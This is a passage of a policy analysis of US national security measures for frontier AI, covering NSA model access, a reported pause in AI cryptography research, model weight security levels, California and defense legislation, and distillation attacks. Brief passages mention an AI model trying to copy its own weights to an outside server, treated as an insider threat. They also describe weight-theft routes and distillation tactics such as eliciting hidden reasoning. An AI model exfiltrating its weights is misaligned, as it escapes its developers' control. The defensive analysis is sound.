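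The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported industry concern that the 90-day period would delay products or prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests.

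Trump attached conditions to this access that he left out of section 4(c). The framework must protect confidentiality and intellectual property, guard against insider threats, and limit how officials use and disclose what they receive. These conditions are needed because each official who can use an unreleased model is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

The order also rules out interpreting its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. Developers can choose whether to take part in the framework, but as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, they cannot opt out of an NSA assessment, and officials need not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA applies the designation using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The law firm Wilson Sonsini also thinks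 developers have limited ability to challenge a designation.

Koopman's complaint is fair, although the order imposes no duties on a company whose model is labeled a "covered frontier model." The company can still refuse access and release the model. The label would matter more if another department used it to decide which models need an export license, or if customers and insurers started asking about it.

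### The NSA's access to models

The NSA had access to important models before either directive. In April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA did not. Anthropic was holding the model back because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model even though Pentagon officials called Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

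In May, the administration was still debating whether to put Commerce or the intelligence agencies in charge of evaluating new models (Defense One, 2026). Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. That is a good argument for letting the NSA use the models, but it does not show that the NSA should also decide which ones deserve special scrutiny.

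Commerce had the better-documented program. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to provide access. After the June order, Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, the public lost information about testing just as the NSA took on more of the testing.

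The voluntary program was under way by August. But the White House told major developers that it would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). There is little reason to protect these weights from theft, but there is more reason to test these models' hacking abilities than those of other models, because a developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

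On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, wrote that the talks with developers were also meant to speed up the NSA's own purchases of AI. The agency is therefore a tester, a customer and, under section 4(c), a source of security help. A developer that wants to refuse one of these relationships may worry about harming the other two.

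No agency or company appears to have publicly attributed a partnership to section 4(c), though some may exist in secret. The CAISI agreements predate NSPM-11 and concern testing. In September, Defense One (2026) described the NSA's heavy engagement with frontier companies but linked the agency's work to the June executive order.

### The cryptography dispute

The most revealing contacts between the NSA and AI companies became public in December 2026. They concern cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. A faster way to solve such a problem could let an attacker read private messages or forge digital signatures.

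Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. On December 2, the NSA had urged organizations to move to those standards at once.

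*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios a day after the companies' announcement, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

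Reuters published more detail the same day in a report that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had practically stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

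According to Reuters, the NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA was considering a requirement that it be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how many companies they would cover.

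The NSA responded on December 8 that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said in the same statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), that foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies to defend against them. According to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial does not rule out such a request, since an agency can ask companies to stop work in one field without slowing AI as a whole.

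The two companies that made the joint announcement support some restrictions. They have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But their announcement does not mention a pause, and they defend continued testing on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

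OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" in a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. His view would make NSA control of this field at least partly a concession by the industry, not only something officials imposed.

Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry heavyweights and independent experts thought research controls would hurt national security. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not.

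Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but a pause could still be useful if it kept a dangerous method out of foreign hands while organizations replaced their old encryption. The timing makes that difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese researchers are that close in cryptography too, they could find the weaknesses before most organizations have replaced their encryption.

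A pause would also protect only partly against theft. Spies could not steal a result that researchers had not produced, but a spy who copied the model's weights could use them to try to produce it. Protecting the model and the few people working on the problem would address both risks, and section 4(c) provides for that kind of help.

The proposed clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers. The other Reuters source said officials might classify some non-American cryptographers' work and bar them from it. But to classify a company's independent research, the government would need either a new law or some control over the research, for example through a contract. An agreement that gave the NSA the first look at findings might lead to a dispute over whether the government had that control.

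Antitrust law is another complication. If the companies had agreed with one another to stop research, an official's informal encouragement would not normally have protected them from an antitrust case. Their reported pauses started at different times, which suggests they decided separately.

Neither VandeHei nor Lotz ties any of these contacts to NSPM-11. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters report on the NSA's statement, published by The Straits Times, does not mention the memorandum either. The statement describes the kind of work that section 4(c) calls for, and the reported pause at Anthropic began in the month of the deadline. But the talks were under way by the summer, and the NSA had dealt with AI companies for years. The memorandum may have encouraged the contacts, or they might have happened without it.

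### When a voluntary arrangement becomes regulation

The NSA has asked cryptographers for restraint before. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. Researchers could decline, or ignore the agency's advice and publish. Some cooperated for years, and the arrangement remained voluntary because researchers faced few consequences for refusing.

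An AI company may risk more by refusing a security partnership than by accepting one. NSPM-11 sets no penalty for refusing, but a developer that gets a request from the NSA may well remember the export controls on two Anthropic models in June and Emil Michael's threat to use such controls against companies that do not cooperate.

VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what authority officials used, so it is unclear whether they gave orders or advice. If developers treat a rejection as final, the government is in practice approving models before release, which the June 2 order does not authorize. The order's disclaimer would give little help to a company whose model was rejected, because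 it limits only how officials may read that section of the order, and neither the order nor NSPM-11 creates a right enforceable in court.

Secrecy has a justification in this field, since officials can hardly explain a request to stop research without revealing what the research might break. VandeHei himself calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects that the voluntary framework for testing models could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

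Formal rules would have some advantages for the companies. When an agency issues an ordinary regulation, companies can usually comment on a draft, read the final text and challenge it in court, and the rule applies to their competitors too. A developer that stops its research after a private request has none of these advantages and cannot be sure that its competitors have also stopped.

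## Protecting model weights from theft

Model weights are probably what a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal from an AI developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Someone who had the weights could run a model like these for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers of calculations fit together, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

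A thief who has a model's weights can run the model without anything further from the developer, whereas most stolen software loses value quickly because the thief misses later updates and many programs need the maker's servers. The thief can use the model where the developer cannot monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Studying the copy may also reveal inputs that make the original fail, which is a security risk if American agencies depend on it.

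A developer whose model weights are stolen cannot get the copy back. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of a model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the links, but people who already had the weights could keep sharing them. RAND cites this leak and one from the French company Mistral, and counts at least one of them, arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. A spy service would presumably not post the weights, and the developer's own files would still be in place, so the developer might never learn of the theft.

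A stolen model becomes outdated. One estimate in the cryptography dispute put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a Chinese thief would gain about three months on most tasks. The gain could be much larger for a model that a company keeps from the public because of one unusual ability, such as hacking.

Developers have other secrets, including code, training data and research methods. A second report by RAND, on "algorithmic insights", explains why these are harder to protect. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can remember a good idea after leaving the company, though she could not memorize a trillion weights. A rival who gets only the idea still has to pay to train a model.

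### Routes to theft and known cases

RAND's first report identified 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND included a method only if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

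Most methods of stealing model weights start with one of a few kinds of access. An outsider can break into the developer's network and work toward the servers that hold the weights. An employee may already have permission to read them, and may have joined the company to spy or come under pressure later. An intruder can also start with a company that supplies the developer's software or services. A repair technician or burglar with physical access can remove a drive or attach a device to a server. Someone who alters a chip before delivery may be able to extract data from inside the developer's defenses.

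No leading American developer appears to have publicly reported a theft of frontier weights since the start of 2025. The closest known case occurred in April 2026, when, according to the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This happened on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. The group could use the model, but there is no public evidence that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the problem by cutting off the access.

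Other cases concern code and trade secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying files about Google's AI chips and data centers in 2022 and 2023. In August 2025, the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging he took confidential files about its Grok models. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

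The lack of reported weight thefts is only weak evidence that none occurred. Few laws require a developer to disclose a theft, and a skilled thief would try to leave no trace.

### RAND's five security levels

Most specialists now use the scale introduced in RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and 6 from government national security work. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and for each class describes a set of defenses that could plausibly stop it.

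| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking organization on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
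| SL5 | A leading state hacking organization on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same government can be the attacker at SL4 and SL5. The two levels differ in how badly it wants the model, which a developer cannot easily find out. All the levels are points on a continuous range, and no official body certifies that a company has reached one.

The budgets date from 2024, and attackers' tools have improved since. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warned in a 2025 proposal published by the think tank IFP that AI models would increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he is right, a company that reached SL3 in 2024 and has not improved its defenses may no longer meet it.

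### What developers say they meet

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. This is an outside estimate, and it is hard to compare with the companies' own statements because each company uses its own terms.

Anthropic has given the most detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a standard called ASL-3, which it said should protect the weights from criminal groups and other sophisticated attackers short of a government targeting the company. Shortly before the release, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers theft by insiders, so Anthropic was promising somewhat less than SL3 there.

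Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for a model that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. The framework did not state which level Google's systems had reached. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for models the company rates "High" in a dangerous ability, but it doesn't specify a RAND level. Since July 2025, OpenAI has rated some models "High" in biology.

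None of the three claimed it could stop a determined government. RAND had written that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited that judgment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, giving SL5 as an example of a safeguard that one company might be unable to achieve alone.

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies. The group published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed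 to the draft, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### Fewer copies and a limit on outgoing data

The simplest defense is to keep the weights in fewer places. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. RAND points out that most people who use a model at work don't need to read the weights. They can send it questions through an interface that returns only answers. The restriction mainly affects researchers who study or modify a model's inner workings, who can no longer copy it to whatever machine is convenient. A company with customers around the world also has a commercial reason to run copies in many data centers.

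Limiting outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, for a total of 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a thief could copy the whole file in about 27 minutes. If the hardware at the edge of the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days. That is more than twice the estimated 90-day Chinese lag, so comparable models might be available elsewhere by the time the thief had the whole file.

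The 200-day figure holds only if all outgoing data passes through the limit, since someone who walks out with a 2-terabyte drive avoids it altogether. The intruder must also be unable to change the limit, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it. A thief could shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, at some loss of quality, and finish in 100 days. If four data centers held copies and each had its own limit, an intruder in all four could take a quarter of the smaller file from each and finish in 25 days.

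The limit also has to leave room for the model's real work. Thiergart and colleagues state that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave the site. If 100 million people each receive 2,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, their answers total 1.2 terabytes a day. A thief who could hide the weights in a similar volume of traffic could take them in less than two days. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would allow the company to serve only about 830,000 of those people from that site. The method therefore suits a model that a company uses internally much better than a popular chatbot.

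Some developers already limit data leaving the systems that hold their model weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, but it did not publish their size.

### Isolated networks

The draft SL5 standard goes further and requires the whole network to be disconnected from the internet. Within that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves" that are isolated even further. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and digitally signed. Staff cannot freely write and run code inside an enclave. AI models that do research run their experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

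Isolation slows work down and rules out connecting enclaves in different cities by an ordinary fast link, so anything above the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The buildings would also be expensive, with radio shielding, no windows except where safety codes require them, and entrances with two interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an employee in.

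Customers could not query a model on such a network over the internet. The standard is mainly intended for companies close to automating AI research, which could gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. To meet SL5 in this form, a company that runs a large commercial service today would have to close the service or keep its most capable model for internal use.

### Encryption while the model runs

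Companies routinely encrypt files in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The chip uses a built-in secret key to prove to a separate system that it is genuine and running approved software. It receives the key to the weights only after this check, and decrypts them inside its own protected memory. In principle, even the server's administrator can see only encrypted data.

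Current chips only partly do this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to get data out, even if each is harmless alone. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated a physical attack using less than $1,000 of equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, and could use such keys to undermine the checks on Nvidia chips.

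Better chips would take years to design, and a developer has little influence over a finished design. Meanwhile, confidential computing gives useful protection against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, but much less against someone who can open the server.

### Two people and careful vetting

If two people must approve any movement of the weights, a single bribed or careless employee cannot release them. The draft standard also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold the most sensitive equipment. These rules require little technology but a lot of staff time, because someone must always be available to approve urgent repairs. The protection fails if the two people collude or if one approves requests without reading them.

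Vetting is meant to make such failures rarer. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with simple background checks at the bottom and interviews with employees and their references at the top. Monitoring increases with each tier, and people in the top tier may face restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of government clearances that private companies can manage, but leave open whether it is enough. A foreign government willing to spend years could prepare a recruit whose references all check out.

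The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server as an insider threat. Vetting does not help against this threat, but the data limit and the isolated network apply to models as well as people.

### What the government can add

The table matches each defense with the kinds of help in section 4(c) that seem most relevant.

| Defense | Relevant help in section 4(c) | What only a government can supply | What the company decides |
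|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Red-team exercises | Very little | Where the weights are and who can read them |
| Limit on outgoing data | Red-team exercises, threat intelligence | Secret knowledge of how foreign spies hide data in ordinary traffic | The size of the limit |
| Isolated network | Data center security, technical support | Classified knowledge of attacks on isolated systems | How much speed and revenue to give up |
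| Encryption in use | Joint research | Secret evidence of tampering with chips | Which chips to buy |
| Two-person approval | Red-team exercises | Very little | Which actions need approval |
| Staff vetting | Help with vetting | Checks against intelligence files, security clearances | Whom to hire and what access to give |

The government contributes most in vetting and hardware, where companies face foreign intelligence services directly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to get adequate vetting. They also mention the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program, which approves chipmakers for sensitive work but is closed to companies without government contracts.

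Developers can adopt several of the other defenses without secret information from the NSA, such as removing weights from laptops, slowing the outgoing connection and requiring a second signature. Government hackers could show that a company's current defenses fail, but section 4(c) would not oblige the company to change them. Moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore depends largely on what companies are willing to spend, while reaching SL5 probably depends on both spending and secret information.

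### California's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

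The word "unreleased" seems to describe the weights rather than the model, so it would cover a model that the public can query through an API, as long as the company has not released the weights.

The act sets no minimum level of security. A company can comply by promising little and doing what it promised, and it may redact details from the published version to protect its cybersecurity. The act has more force against false statements, because a company that exaggerates its defenses can face a civil penalty. The legislation-tracking service BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million.

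Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy service copied a model and quietly used it for its own research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

### Federal law on defense contractors

Congress has gone further with companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60 (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), became law on December 18, 2025, and contains three relevant sections.

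*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards and then use the Pentagon's purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. The framework covers AI systems the department acquires and their components, "including model weights". Its strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

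That wording could matter more for private weights than anything in NSPM-11. The covered components include everything involved in developing and deploying the system, and the covered contractors include companies that store or host it. If the Pentagon buys access to a commercial model, the rules could apply to the original weights in the developer's data center. Pentagon lawyers could read the section more narrowly, since Congress also asked for requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology and to each contractor's task.

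Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, expects the standards to become procurement requirements, but under the section they bind a contractor only once the Pentagon has put them into its rules or taken a similar step.

Section 1512 deals with the department's own policy. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) describes it as covering tampering, data leaks and attempts to manipulate models through their inputs. A report to Congress was due on August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

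Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA director must write guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify which parts of the supply chain and development process would help an adversary most. The section imposes no duty on companies, which can choose whether to help write the guidance. The director can publish it in classified form and decide who receives it. Congress gave the NSA this explicit task on theft six months before Trump signed NSPM-11, whose public text names only distillation.

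### Bills that would require reports

Two Senate bills would fill part of the gap in reporting. One is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced on June 2. For companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, the bill defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights out. Unlike California's definition, it does not require that anyone be hurt.

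In October she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a bill aimed at AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and confirm at least every 90 days that this information is accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. The Pentagon's existing 72-hour rule for intrusions may not apply to a commercial server that stores weights.

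Neither proposal was law in early December. Congress often passes such measures as part of the annual defense act. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the version of the 2027 act that the full House had passed by mid-October with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, was still a bill. Section 234 of that bill would set up a pilot program on automated tools for managing data security in AI systems.

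### Should standards be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory standards is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. It loses part of its investment, but other people suffer if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or design weapons. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. RAND similarly argues that when a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, the views of one internal security team can affect everyone else.

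Competition also discourages strong security, because isolated networks and two-person approval slow research, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. A rule that applied to all AI companies would remove that disadvantage, at least among American ones. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that sites training frontier models are a distinct kind of target because so much value is concentrated in them. On that view, standards written for ordinary data centers are poorly suited to these sites.

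Opponents of strict rules can point to the same delays. If the rules slowed every American developer by several months, the country might lose as much of its lead as it would from a theft. Congress addressed this concern in section 1513, which requires the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits.

A mandate would also need a standard to enforce, and the best-developed one for SL5 is a preliminary draft that leaves open whether private vetting is good enough. Requiring SL5 today would amount to banning the most capable commercial models. Requiring SL3 would change little if the leading companies already meet it. SL4 is the more interesting target, but it would be costly, perhaps too costly for smaller developers. Any mandate would have to exempt companies that choose to publish their weights.

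Mandatory reporting is easier to justify than mandatory defenses. A report costs little, does not depend on an unfinished technical standard, and could warn other developers about attackers who may target them next. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to "exploit any weak link" and that the Pentagon needed the visibility to stop insiders. His bill also creates a risk, because a government list of everyone with access to the weights of the leading American models would be very useful to a foreign spy service. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by asking only for the number of people with access and their roles, and leaving the names with the companies until there is an investigation.

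## Countering distillation, the copying of a model through its answers

A developer can secure its model's weights, but it still has to send the model's answers to customers, and a rival can train another model on those answers. This is the only threat named in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which calls it "malicious distillation attacks".

### How a copier works

Developers use distillation to make versions of their own models that cost much less to run. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and engineers train a smaller "student" model on the answers until it responds in much the same way. A company can copy a competitor's model by using it as the teacher.

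A developer copying a model begins by choosing prompts that draw out an ability its own model lacks. One example in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

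The copier then collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. A worked solution to an equation gives the student model a method to imitate, so it learns more about solving the next one than it would from the answer alone. Partly for this reason, developers often hide or shorten their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step.

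Engineers then filter the collected answers. They can run the code, compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and discard failures and near-duplicates. Where there is no single right answer, a model can grade the responses, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek also used Claude for this. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

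In the last step, engineers adjust the weights of a model they already have until it tends to produce answers like the collected ones. The resulting model's weights will differ from the teacher's, and it will gain only abilities that the teacher used to answer the prompts.

Defenses that protect the weights do little against distillation because the copier needs so little data. A token averages about four characters of English, so a billion tokens of answers take up roughly 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing those weights would take 200 days, but copying a billion tokens of answers would take less than ten hours. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the copier would pay $15,000 for them. The developer could set a lower limit, but that would also restrict the answers it could send to paying customers.

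### Where ordinary use ends

NSPM-11 does not define a malicious distillation attack, and much distillation is legitimate. Developers distill their own models, and some let others do so. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that expressly allows distillation.

Other distillation breaches a contract without looking much like an attack. American developers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to build competing models. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They restricted Alpaca to noncommercial use, partly because of OpenAI's terms. A startup that sold a similar model would breach those terms, even if it had paid for every answer under its own name.

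US officials use the word "malicious" only for larger and more deceptive distillation, involving false accounts, disguised locations and tricks to expose a model's hidden reasoning. They also favor the term "industrial-scale", but have not published the number of requests at which distillation qualifies.

It is less clear whether such copying is theft. US copyright law protects only works by human authors, so a developer has a weak claim to own its model's answers. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which distillation most resembles, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. Using false accounts to collect the answers may therefore matter more in court than training a model on them. A developer also has a claim for breach of contract, but would struggle to enforce it against a company in China.

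American developers are in an awkward position when they defend intellectual property. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of double standards, calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese developers publish their weights and allow others to build on them. An American company can distill R1 without the false accounts that US officials allege Chinese companies used, so "fraud"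 describes the alleged conduct better than "theft" does.

### From company complaints to NSPM-11

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most of the accounts might have looked normal individually.

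Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The developers reached it through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

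Anthropic competes with these companies and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips, so it is not a neutral source. But other companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told members of a House committee that month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). Google described an attack on its Gemini model using 100,000 queries.

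The White House responded on April 23 with NSTM-4, a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the heads of executive departments and agencies as the addressees. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, but he named no companies.

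Kratsios promised that the administration would warn American developers about the campaigns, make it easier for them to coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

Six weeks later, in NSPM-11, Trump gave the defensive part of this work to the four lead officials of section 4(c), who only have to consult Kratsios. The section does not cover punishing distillers, so the partnerships do not include that part of NSTM-4.

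In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to alarm US officials. A senior White House official accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it.

### The advisory of September 8

The fullest public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work, rather than a supplement to it. The trade publication SecureWorld notes in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the agencies refer to both NSPM-11 and NSTM-4.

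| Company | When | American models the agencies list | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
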